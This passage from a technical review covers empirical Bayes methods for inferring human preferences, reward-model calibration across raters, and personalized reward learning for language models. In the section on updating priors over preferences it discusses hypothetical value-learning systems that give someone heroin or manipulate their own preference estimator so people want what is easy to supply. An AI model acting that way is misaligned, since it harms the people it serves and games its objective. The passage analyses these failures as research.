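posterior mean = Y + V f′(Y)/f(Y).

Like Robbins's formula for counts, this uses only the distribution of the scores, so the designer never has to remove the blur caused by noise. A posterior quantile, however, depends on how much of the population lies on each side of a sharp cut-off, and estimating that requires high-frequency detail that the noise has almost erased.

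Xie proves that this difficulty affects every method. For a moderately smooth population, the worst-case error in a quantile can fall no faster than (ln k)^(−3/4), where k is the number of people. Going from a thousand people to a million would then reduce the error by about 40 per cent, whereas an error that shrank with 1/√k would fall by 97 per cent. The error in the posterior mean shrinks at close to this faster rate. A system can therefore estimate what people want with data from far fewer people than it needs to measure how uncertain those estimates are.

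Xie's simulations are more encouraging than the theory. They cover eight populations, including one shaped like a bell curve, one with two peaks, and several in which everyone has one of a few exact values. The results below are for the noisiest setting, where the average sampling variance is ten times the variance of the true values.

| Method | People | Average coverage across the eight populations | Shorter than raw intervals by |
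|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | 100 | 85–94% | 70–74% |
| Robust, variance only | 100 | 96–97% | 48–55% |
| Nonparametric | 100 | 93–96% | 54–59% |
| Normal prior | 1,000 | 90–98% | 68–71% |
| Robust, variance only | 1,000 | 96–99.8% | 44–48% |
| Nonparametric | 1,000 | 94–97% | 57–68% |

With a hundred people, the normal-prior intervals did worst when the population was normal, with coverage of 85 per cent. This was caused by error in the estimated variance, not by the assumed shape of the distribution. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the robust method because it leaves out the kurtosis constraint, which would have shortened some of that method's intervals.

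The nonparametric intervals do well partly because Xie chooses the amount of smoothing to keep average coverage at the stated level. When the population's shape is hard to learn, the main effect is therefore longer intervals. The extra length was greatest for populations with sharp spikes or only a few exact values, such as the two-group example. Xie's proofs assume a smooth distribution, so they don't apply to these populations.

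The statistician James Berger wrote in a published comment on Morris's paper that there are rarely enough data to estimate a prior without assuming its shape. Xie's results with a hundred people suggest that he was too pessimistic about average coverage, though they provide little evidence about coverage for small groups. The method also treats each person's sampling variance as known. *Nonparametric f-Modeling for Empirical Bayes Inference with Unequal and Unknown Variances* (2026) builds similar intervals from posterior quantiles when the variances differ and the designer has to estimate them.

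### Deciding whom to pool

All of these methods treat people as exchangeable, but a designer often knows in advance that some people are different. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, describes the "Clemente problem", named after the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who was batting .400 after 45 at-bats. Shrinkage cut the total squared error for 18 players by more than two thirds, but it predicted that Clemente would hit .294 for the rest of the season, and he hit .346. That error of .052 was hardly better than the .054 from using his early average. Fans already knew that he was an exceptional hitter, but the calculation treated him like the other players.

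People who don't belong in a group can also worsen the estimates for everyone else, as Morris warned when he discussed adding a pitcher to the 18 batters. In the ten-user example, where B̂ was 0.5, suppose the designer adds an eleventh user who scores 8 units above the others' mean. The sum of squares rises from 14 to 72, and B̂ falls to 0.11. The original ten users lose most of the benefit of pooling, and the newcomer's estimate moves 0.8 units toward a group they may have nothing in common with.

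Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, shows a similar distortion in both directions. Researchers had compared brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others at 15,443 locations. Analyzing all locations together flagged 189 differences in the front half of the brain and 9 in the back. Analyzing each half separately, with the same target of at most one false discovery in ten, flagged 281 in the front and none in the back. Pooling had hidden some apparent differences in the front half and produced doubtful ones in the back.

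A designer who knows which characteristic matters can include it in the prior. If everyone in the 5 per cent minority used a screen reader, and the system recorded this, it could predict a preference of 3 for them and 0 for everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this for gender. If gender is among the characteristics used to predict the prior mean, their average guarantee holds separately for men and women, provided that the spread and kurtosis around the predictions are the same for both or the designer estimates them separately. Including a characteristic in the prior does not help a group whose members the designer cannot identify.

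Fitting a completely separate prior to each group also has a drawback, because small groups give noisy estimates. Suppose ten users who share a language have preferences with A = 1 and V = 1, and the rest of the population has the same spread but a mean δ units away. Shrinking the ten users' estimates toward the main population's mean gives an expected squared error of 0.5 + 0.25δ². A prior fitted to the ten alone gives 0.65, by Morris's formula. The separate prior is more accurate only if the means differ by more than about 0.77. The threshold is 1.1 for a group of five and 0.24 for a group of a hundred.

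Statisticians at the US Census Bureau faced this choice with income estimates for about 15,000 areas of fewer than 500 people. The 1970 census had collected income data from only a fifth of households, so an area's own figure was too erratic to use alone. As Morris describes, they predicted each area's income from housing values and tax returns, then shrank the area's own figure toward that prediction. This let them use data from other areas to improve each estimate without assuming that all the areas had the same average income.

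Efron offers another compromise for questions such as whether a user has any real preference at all. He thinks a fully separate analysis may be too much to ask of a group with fewer than a few hundred cases, so for such a group he starts from the pooled answer and adjusts it:

The probability that a user with a given score in a given group has no preference equals the probability of no preference among all users with that score, multiplied by the group's share of users with that score and no preference, and divided by the group's share of all users with that score.

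Suppose 40 per cent of all users with a certain score have no real preference. If a group makes up 8 per cent of users with that score, but only 2 per cent of the users with that score who have no preference, the probability that a group member with that score has no preference is 0.40 × 2/8, or 10 per cent. The designer can count the 8 per cent directly, but usually has to estimate the 2 per cent by assuming that users with no preference have the same distribution of scores in every group. A small group provides little data for checking that assumption.

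## When the model of human choice is fitted to the same behaviour

The corrections so far mostly assume that the designer knows how noisy people's choices are. In practice, designers often estimate the noise from the same choices they use for the prior and the update. In the normal model, the scores have a variance of V + A, where V is the variance from noise and A is the variance from real differences between people. If each person supplies only one score, including more people improves the estimate of V + A but doesn't help separate V from A.

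Suppose the sum is 2, and the designer assumes that V = 0.5 and A = 1.5 when in fact V = 1.5 and A = 0.5. The system moves each score a quarter of the way to the mean instead of three quarters. It reports a variance of 0.375 for each person, but its expected squared error is 0.875, so its 95 per cent intervals cover only 80 per cent of true preferences. A million more users would not change this, because the wrong split fits their scores as well as the right one.

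Behaviour depends on what people want and on how they choose, including how consistent and how biased their choices are. Researchers may therefore have to estimate the prior, the noise level and the biases together from one dataset.

### Strong preferences or consistent choices

The logistic choice model can include a number c for how consistently a person chooses the option with the higher reward:

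P(a over b) = σ(c × (r(a) − r(b))).

At c = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a large c they almost always choose the better option. But the probability depends only on the product of c and the reward difference. A user with c = 1 and a reward difference of 1 picks the short answer 73 per cent of the time, and so does a user with c = 0.5 and a difference of 2. More generally, in a larger family of choice models, multiplying every scale by a number and dividing every coefficient by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged (*Nested logit*, 2026).

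Researchers deal with this by convention. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that they usually fix the amount of noise and estimate the rewards, but could equally fix one reward coefficient and estimate the noise. The convention is harmless for predicting one user's choices, but it matters when a system weighs one user against another. Suppose two colleagues share an assistant, and one picks short answers 73 per cent of the time while the other picks long answers 73 per cent of the time. Their choices fit at least two accounts. They may be equally consistent, in which case their preferences are equally strong. Or the first may be half as consistent as the second, in which case the first person's preference is twice as strong and the assistant should probably favour short answers.

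Hess describes a similar ambiguity in travel choices. If richer travellers pay more to save a minute, money may matter less to them or time may matter more. We can distinguish these explanations if everyone's choices are equally noisy, because travellers who care less about money should then choose less predictably. This test fails if the noise can vary with income.

Ratios of one person's rewards avoid the problem because c cancels. If a user chooses between answers that differ in length and waiting time, the designer doesn't need to know c to estimate how many extra seconds the user would wait for a shorter answer.

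It is also unclear what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually treat it as something the person cares about but the researcher cannot see. Early Bayesian work on inferring rewards treated the noise as error. For a single choice, both views give the same formula. If Mara usually picks short answers but picks a long one today, she may have wanted more detail or she may have clicked the wrong button. An assistant that overrode her choice would help her only in the second case.

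### Asking the same question twice

Suppose many users each answer one question, and 70 per cent choose option A. Every user might pick A with probability 0.7, or 70 per cent of users might always pick A while the rest never do. We can't tell from the answers which of these populations, or which mixture of them, we have.

Asking every user the same question twice distinguishes random choices from fixed ones. If each user picks A with probability 0.7 both times, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if each user's answer is fixed. More generally, if the probability of picking A averages 0.7 across users and has variance v, the chance is 0.58 + 2v.

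| Population | Choose A the first time | Give the same answer twice | Choose A again after choosing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has probability 0.7 | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| Probabilities vary (beta, α = 0.7, β = 0.3) | 70% | 79% | 85% |
| 70% always choose A, the rest never | 70% | 100% | 100% |

A system needs the last column to predict a user's next choice, and with one answer per user, that figure could be anywhere between 70 and 100 per cent. Hess gives the standard likelihood for repeated choices, which multiplies each person's choice probabilities together and then averages over the population. With one choice per person, this likelihood depends only on the average probability. An empirical Bayes procedure would return whichever spread its starting point or default settings favoured. If the hyperprior treats the mean and the spread as independent, hierarchical Bayes would return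 the hyperprior for the spread unchanged. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but the designer's assumption still determines the result.

A small number of repeats would help a lot. With 500 users, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 58 per cent from 79. The test assumes that users answer afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more consistent than they are, and if their preferences change between the two questions, they look less consistent. Even with repeats, a user who really does pick A 70 per cent of the time may still have a weak preference or may choose inconsistently.

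Steinhardt and Evans give a political version of the problem. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6 per cent may have switched to the candidate and 4 per cent away. Pollsters would have to follow the same voters to tell which happened. Mixing people together can also make the choice model look wrong. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds that differences between people are enough to explain well why some choices seem to violate the assumption that randomness depends only on how close the options are in value. Another explanation is that some options are hard to compare.

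### Biases that look like preferences

Steinhardt and Evans simulate a system that fits both the reward and the noise but leaves out a bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her reward by 1, or wait. A fully rational person who thought the task worth doing would do it on the first day, because finishing later is slightly worse. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

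One model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise, whose level can be adjusted to fit her behaviour. Even so, each day she puts off the task, this model assigns a higher probability to the false conclusion that she doesn't care about it, and after six days that probability is very high. When she finally does the task, the estimate returns almost to where it started, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. Another model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, and never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

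Checking predictions may not expose such an error. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a system could learn people's biases and preferences at the same time, without assuming anything about either. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning and mistakes. The resulting policy, π = p(R), specifies what the person would do in every situation.

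Suppose the system already knows π perfectly, so that more observations would add nothing. For any reward function at all, some planner produces π. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. All pairs that produce π give the observed behaviour the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities at

P(p₁, R₁ | π) / P(p₂, R₂ | π) = P(p₁, R₁) / P(p₂, R₂).

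If several pairs of preferences and choice model explain the behaviour equally well, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Empirical Bayes can't improve on this, because fitting a prior to the behaviour favours only pairs that explain it better.

A natural response is to give simpler explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that produces π contains enough information to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit:

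- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else.

Any sensible account of a person has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. A system therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Mara likes short answers or hates them and reliably chooses badly.

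Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify where the person makes mistakes. This argument is informal and rests on assumptions about complexity. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on it.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but a designer would need to know a good deal about human preferences to pick such a language. They also consider counting a program's running time, but that doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but they expect other absurd pairs to take their place.

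The result matters less for a system that only predicts behaviour, since all the pairs predict the same behaviour. It matters when the system tries to get people what they want, though even then the standard assumption that people choose roughly what they want can work well in a familiar setting. Rawat and Rust describe how Google researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Few people systematically choose the wrong route home, so the assumption is probably much safer for route choice than for procrastination or addiction.

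Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what counts as evidence of a person's reward. In their example, a spelling bee contestant gets a letter wrong, swears and blushes. People infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly by treating embarrassment as a sign of failure. A system could adopt the same assumption, but it would have to avoid concluding that its job is to prevent embarrassment. People largely agree about which behaviour is irrational, which gives designers a starting point.

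A designer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In a second example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action fits both motives, but the calculations behind it differ. Inspecting those calculations would help only if the designer knew what each part represented.

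### A prior needs a rule for updating it

Armstrong applied this argument to Bayesian value learning in an online post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* People often responded to his work by suggesting that an AI system could start with a prior over preferences and update it. He argues that such a prior is of little use alone, and that the rule for updating it "contains almost the entirety of the problem". The rule has to connect behaviour to preferences, and a common one is that people know their true reward function and pursue it with some random error. A system using this rule could give someone heroin, see them ask for more, and conclude, correctly by its own standards, that heroin is what they want.

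A more accurate rule would be that people have an imperfect idea of what they want and are biased in pursuing it. This is true but too vague to use until someone specifies the imperfections and biases. Armstrong therefore thinks designers need a joint prior over reward functions and behaviour, which he regards as essentially the same as the normative assumptions.

One commenter replied that the heroin example depends on how the designer builds the system. Suppose one component estimates preferences with a fixed rule, and another chooses actions to get a high score from that estimator. The second component can then raise its score by manipulating the first, making people want things that are easy to supply. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a single agent both learns the person's reward function and acts on it. If it reasons correctly within its own model, it can't expect its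 actions to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible posteriors must equal its prior.

Armstrong answered that the problem doesn't require two components, because a system following the wrong rule would treat the heroin as a good way to satisfy the person, not as manipulation. The commenter agreed that a single agent could test whether someone likes heroin, draw the wrong conclusion and act on it. The two disagreed mainly about whether the agent would do so deliberately to make its goal easier.

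The reply solves only part of the problem, because the average posterior is guaranteed to equal the prior only if the system is right about how preferences affect behaviour. Suppose the system gives a 10 per cent probability to the person wanting heroin. It assumes that after a dose, 95 per cent of people who want heroin ask for more, and 5 per cent of others do. A request then raises the probability to 68 per cent, but the posterior still averages 10 per cent over the responses the system expects. If the drug in fact makes 95 per cent of all people ask for more, whatever they wanted before, the posterior averages 64 per cent.

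Another commenter separated two problems that the heroin example combines. People's actions may reflect their values poorly even when nobody interferes, and a system's actions may damage a person so that their later behaviour no longer reflects those values. A better choice model might solve the first problem, but the second calls for limits on what the system may do before it knows the person's values.

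### Learning a prior over rewards from several tasks

Some systems learn a prior over reward functions from demonstrations of several tasks or by several people. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a sequence of actions. The two methods below, both several years old, handle the choice model differently.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf learn the distribution of rewards and the distribution of consistency together. Their basic algorithm has four steps.

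1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior, with one distribution for rewards and another for consistency.
2. For each demonstration, draw a reward function and a value of c from that population, and work out how such a person would act.
3. Calculate the probability of each observed demonstration and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the candidate's weight.
4. Repeat many times and average the rewards, using the weights.

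One method fixes the scale by requiring each person's rewards to be non-negative and add up to one over all situations. Larger rewards can then no longer be offset by lower consistency, but the method assumes that everyone's rewards have the same total.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the logistic form "rather awkward and hard to justify", so they also proposed an alternative. It puts a prior on how far people's behaviour falls short of optimal, infers each person's policy, and favours rewards under which that policy is close to optimal. The alternative was much more efficient when there was plenty of data.

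One experiment simulated 20 tasks, each with a single 50-step demonstration, and values of c between 2 and 8. The system had to infer each task's reward and act on it. Learning a population of rewards led to better actions than assuming one common reward, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. The simulated people followed the logistic model that the method assumed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the choice model is wrong.

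In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to infer rewards from images, looking for a starting point from which it could learn any new task quickly. For each training task, the algorithm adjusts the network slightly to fit a few demonstrations, tests it on other demonstrations of the same task, and changes the starting point to improve the test result. On a new task, the network begins at the learned starting point and is adjusted in up to about 20 small steps.

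The starting point works like the mean of a prior, because a few small steps can't take the network far from it. In a linear model, stopping early gives the most probable answer under a Gaussian prior centred there. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks. The method also returns a single reward function rather than a posterior, so coverage can't be checked.

The tests used simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and 409 new ones. In each task, the agent had to go to an object or place, or pick something up and carry it elsewhere. Each new task came with five demonstrations.

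| Starting point | Navigate, familiar houses | Carry, familiar houses | Navigate, new houses | Carry, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| Best on average over training tasks | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Learned for fast adaptation | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

The learned prior helped most with the harder carrying tasks. Xu and colleagues report overall success rates in familiar houses of 77.3 per cent with the prior and 65.4 per cent from a random start. In new houses, the rates were 82.6 and 76.5 per cent. However, the separate rates imply overall rates of only about 72 and 80 per cent with the prior, so the gains were probably closer to 6 and 3 points. In a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch did as well once there were 20 or more demonstrations.

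Their algorithm fits the prior on one set of demonstrations and tests it on another, which limits the data reuse described earlier. It does not separate preferences from biases, because it assumes the same choice model throughout. If every demonstrator had the same bad habit, the network would presumably learn it as a shared preference.

Two more recent papers extend parts of this approach. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) estimates from the data how many types of reward function a population contains, and compares the inferred rewards with known ones in a simulated world. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to make estimating posterior uncertainty about rewards practical for larger problems, though it does not appear to learn its prior from a population.

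Neither Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf nor Xu and colleagues report a calibration test. They measured how well a system acted on the rewards it inferred, and a system can act well even when its confidence in those inferences is far too high. It is unclear whether either of the 2026 papers tested calibration.

### Data and assumptions that help

A designer can fix the scale of people's rewards by assuming that some quantity matters equally to everyone. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes how researchers do this with the distance from a student's home to each school, which lets them express preferences as willingness to travel. Researchers can also use distance to infer how tastes vary without assuming a shape for their distribution, provided that distance enters a school's value as a separate additive term and is unrelated to families' hidden tastes. The second condition fails if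 families move to be near a school they like.

Asking people what they want provides a different kind of evidence. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses people's stated preferences to control for hidden differences between them when analysing their actual choices. The stated preferences must contain enough information to recover the relevant differences, but they need not be accurate.

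Designers can also observe the same preferences under different conditions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that a person's initial demonstrations and later, targeted ones share one reward function but differ in how much attention the person pays to each feature. Similarly, in the logistic model, if users choose between the same answers once in a hurry and once at leisure, and their rewards stay the same, the designer can estimate how much more consistent they are at leisure, but not the absolute scale of their rewards.

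Sequences of actions create a further ambiguity, even when the choice rule is known. If h is any function that assigns a number to each situation, we can add the discounted expected value of h in the next situation to the reward, and subtract the value of h in the current one, without changing any choice. Rawat and Rust list several ways to narrow the possible rewards, such as assuming a formula for the reward with few unknown numbers, or knowing the reward of one action in every situation. Researchers studying readers of serial fiction, for example, have assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero.

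If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people do when the environment changes. Observing people in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, and observing people who plan over different lengths of time can also identify how much they discount the future. Some predictions about new environments remain reliable even when the reward function isn't fully known.

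These results assume that people plan in a known way, apart from the noise and discounting in the model. Observing Alice in more environments would therefore help a system that already allows for procrastination, but it would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, in which she wants the opposite of everything she chooses.

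## Priors over raters and users in language-model reward learning

Developers of language models collect judgments from hundreds or thousands of people, often only a few dozen from each. Partial pooling suits such data well, but the usual method fits one reward model to all the judgments as if they came from a single person. Several recent methods model differences between people. Some describe each rater's use of a rating scale with two numbers, and others assign each user a distribution over reward functions.

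### Two numbers per rater

PRISM's participants rated answers from 0 to 100. Two of them can agree about which answers are good and still give very different ratings, because one rarely goes below 70 and the other rarely goes above 60. Raj's method, PEBS, describes each rater j with a straight line:

rating = αⱼ × r + βⱼ + noise.

Here r is the score from a reward model that all raters share. The slope αⱼ is the number of points rater j adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset βⱼ is how high or low rater j scores in general. The method has four steps.

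1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. Fit a line to each rater's own ratings, which gives a slope and an offset, each with a sampling variance.
3. Estimate how much slopes really differ by subtracting their average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes. Do the same for offsets.
4. Shrink each rater's slope and offset toward the population mean, using the shrinkage factor V/(V + A) from the normal model.

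In PRISM, raters' offsets have an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. For a rater with six ratings, the fewest Raj allowed, the estimated offset has a sampling variance of 23.5²/6 = 92, compared with a variance of 116 across raters, so the method moves it 44 per cent of the way to the mean. For a rater with 144 ratings, the most anyone gave, it moves the offset only 3 per cent of the way. Raj takes the 23.5 from the residuals of the pooled fit, which include some of the real differences between raters, so the shrinkage is probably a little too strong.

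Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by repeatedly hiding a fifth of each rater's ratings and predicting them from the rest.

| Calibration | Typical error, in rating points | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Separate lines, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

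Most of the gain comes from letting raters differ at all, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. Shrinkage matters more when each person has few ratings. Separate lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while shrunk lines beat it from five onward.

With about three ratings per rater, however, the shrunk lines do worse than the common line, and Raj advises developers to use the common line until a rater has given five. This is surprising because, with the right variances, shrinkage can't do worse on average than giving everyone the population mean. Shrinkage has an average squared error of V(1 − B) = A × B, while the population mean has an error of A. The estimated variances are probably wrong for people with so few ratings.

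Compared with the common line, PEBS reduced the error for 71.9 per cent of raters and increased it for 28.1 per cent. Some of the increases are due to chance, since many raters had only a few hidden ratings. Others probably affect raters whose habits really are unusual. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately where rare, extreme views matter. Fitting separate priors to demographic groups would not help much, because of six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation, only gender was clearly related to the offset, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance.

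### What the correction learns

Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent for shrinking only the slopes. The offset correction still helps when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores so that they contain no information about the answers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning who gives high ratings, which is little evidence of what anyone wants.

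The correction also leaves predicted choices unchanged. A rater's offset cancels when the system compares two answers for that rater, and a positive slope never changes which answer scores higher. The shared model picks the preferred answer in 68.3 per cent of comparisons before and after the correction. Slopes can still change how confident each prediction is, and the average log-probability penalty on hidden comparisons falls by 5.7 per cent. Raj attributes this gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, which is hard to understand because the offsets cancel.

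The size of the gain depends on which ratings are held out for testing. A random split can put ratings from the same conversation in both the training and test sets. When Raj held out each rater's latest ratings instead, the gain was 7.55 per cent, and when he held out whole conversations, it was 5.88 per cent. A competing method that groups users around learned prototypes reached 8.13 per cent on the whole-conversation test.

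The shared reward model creates another overlap. Raj trained it on comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants, most of whom presumably reappear among the 1,394 raters, so a hidden rating may not be entirely new to the system. The model's accuracy is 64.0 per cent for participants it never trained on, compared with the 68.3 per cent above. All four rows of the table use the same reward model, so the ranking is probably sound, but the errors would probably be larger for a completely new rater.

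Raj also gives a formula that predicts the gain from a small pilot study. With n ratings per person and a noise variance of σ², the reduction in squared error from calibrating offsets is

A × nA / (nA + σ²),

and a similar term covers slopes. The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain on four collections of numerical ratings. On MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96 per cent and the actual gain was 0.47 per cent.

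Incorrect variances are a more likely cause than the assumption Raj blames, that differences between raters follow a bell curve. By the theorem Morris cites, the shape of the population doesn't affect the average squared error of this kind of estimate if the variances are right. On a five-point scale, someone whose typical answer is near either end has little room to vary, so a single noise variance doesn't describe everyone well.

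### A guarantee for average error

PEBS uses the same raters to estimate the population and to benefit from the estimate. Raj proves a guarantee for a version of the slope correction that estimates A from a separate group of raters, drawn from the same population. It assumes that slopes and noise are normal, and that the designer knows the population mean and every sampling variance. With k raters, the expected squared error is then at most

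(1 + c/k) × (the error of a designer who knows A),

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as k grows. The constant c can be as large as (64/3)(1 + M)², where M is the largest ratio of V to A for any rater. In PRISM M is about 4, so c could be 533, and with 1,394 raters the guarantee allows an error 38 per cent above the ideal even before the extra term.

Raj therefore simulated the version that reuses the raters, with figures matched to PRISM. With 1,394 raters, the squared error was 0.2 per cent above the ideal on average and 1.7 per cent above it in the worst of 100 simulated populations, so reuse is harmless for this purpose. With 100 raters, the error was about 4 per cent above the ideal on average, but it nearly doubled in one simulated population.

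The average excess is small because the error is lowest when the estimate of A is exactly right, and the error curve is nearly flat around that point. The stated uncertainty is more sensitive to mistakes in that estimate. If V and A are both 1 and the designer estimates A as 0.9, the expected squared error rises by only 0.3 per cent, but the plug-in variance falls from 0.50 to 0.47, about 5 per cent too low.

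PEBS returns one slope and one offset for each rater but no intervals, and Raj tests neither the theorem nor the method for coverage. With more than a thousand raters, error in A would probably have little effect on the coverage of such intervals. Coverage would depend more on whether the offsets are normally distributed and on how the noise behaves near 0 and 100, the ends of the rating scale.

### A prior inside a network

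A slope and an offset cannot represent someone who prefers different answers from everyone else. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, tries to represent such people with two neural networks. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how it works.

1. An encoder reads a user's comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a list z, which represents the user. In their experiments z has 1,024 numbers.
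2. The system draws a value of z from those bell curves.
3. A decoder reads z together with a prompt and an answer, and outputs this user's reward for the answer.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average log-probability of the user's choices − β × KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, 1)).

Here q(z) is the distribution the encoder produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z) is from a standard bell curve and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly training pulls every user's distribution toward that curve.

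VPL fixes the prior on z, and the decoder turns z into rewards. The prior over preferences is therefore the distribution of reward functions that the decoder produces when z is drawn from its prior. Training fits the decoder to all users' choices, so VPL is a form of empirical Bayes in which the decoder's weights are the hyperparameters. Empirical Bayes usually maximises the log-probability of the user's choices under the fitted prior. VPL's objective is a lower bound on this quantity if β is 1 and the log-probabilities are summed rather than averaged.

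Kim and Kim mostly use β = 0.000003. With eight comparisons per user, the distribution that maximises the objective is the one Bayes' rule would give if the user had made each choice about 42,000 times. The encoder can't match that distribution exactly, but training pushes it toward far too much certainty, so a developer can't treat the spread of z as a measure of the system's uncertainty about a user.

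The small β also nearly removes the penalty for memorising. In training, the encoder reads the same comparisons that the decoder has to predict, so it can store the answers in z. Suppose a user's choice is a coin toss. Storing it raises its predicted probability from 50 to 100 per cent, which adds 0.69 to the log-probability and the same amount to the KL term. With β = 1 and log-probabilities summed, the two changes cancel. With β = 0.000003, the penalty is negligible, so storing the choice improves the training objective even though it won't help to predict the user's next choice.

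### When the network ignores the user

VPL can also fail in the opposite direction. A large decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and the answers alone, so it may stop using z. Information in z then no longer improves the predictions, and even a weak pull moves every user's distribution back to the standard bell curve. The system ends up with one reward function for everyone, as it would if the estimated variance A were zero. Machine-learning researchers call this failure posterior collapse.

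Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. Their data come from simulated users, each of whom prefers the answer that GPT-4 scored higher on a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Two user types: accuracy | Active units | Four user types: accuracy | Active units |
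|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every β tested. With two types, it collapsed at the smallest β but not at one ten times larger, so a strong pull toward the prior can't be the whole cause. Even when VPL did not collapse, it was no more accurate than a single reward for everyone, so a network can distinguish between users without learning anything useful about what they want.

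Kim and Kim address this by inventing an opposite for each user, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in every comparison. They train the encoder to give the two users means of opposite sign and the same variances, so its output has to depend on which answer the user chose. They also let the distribution of z take shapes other than a bell curve, and let the decoder adjust how much it relies on z. They still train the encoder and the decoder on the same comparisons, and their experiments measure accuracy but don't check whether the variances are right.

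### Separate comparisons for inferring and scoring

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses sample splitting within each user's answers, dividing their comparisons into a reference set and a target set. The encoder reads only the reference set, and training scores the system on the target set, so storing the reference choices helps only if they are useful for predicting the target choices.

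The encoder turns each reference comparison into a bell curve and multiplies the curves together. As in the normal model, the precisions add up, so the user's distribution narrows with every comparison. The system then compares this distribution with a small number of learned preference styles, each with its own bell curve and reward function. The closer a style is to the user's distribution, the more weight its reward gets. A new user requires only one pass through the encoder and no further training.

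The prior mixes the styles' bell curves, so it changes during training as the system learns from its users. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, replacing this prior with a standard bell curve reduced accuracy from 95.3 to 91.7 per cent. This is decent evidence that learning how users' tastes are distributed improves point predictions.

Lee and colleagues also report calibration. They sort predicted choices into ten groups by predicted probability, then average the gap between each group's predicted probability and the share of its predictions that came true.

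| Data | One reward for everyone | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| PRISM | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Summaries, 100 training comparisons per user | 13.5 points | 7.6 points |
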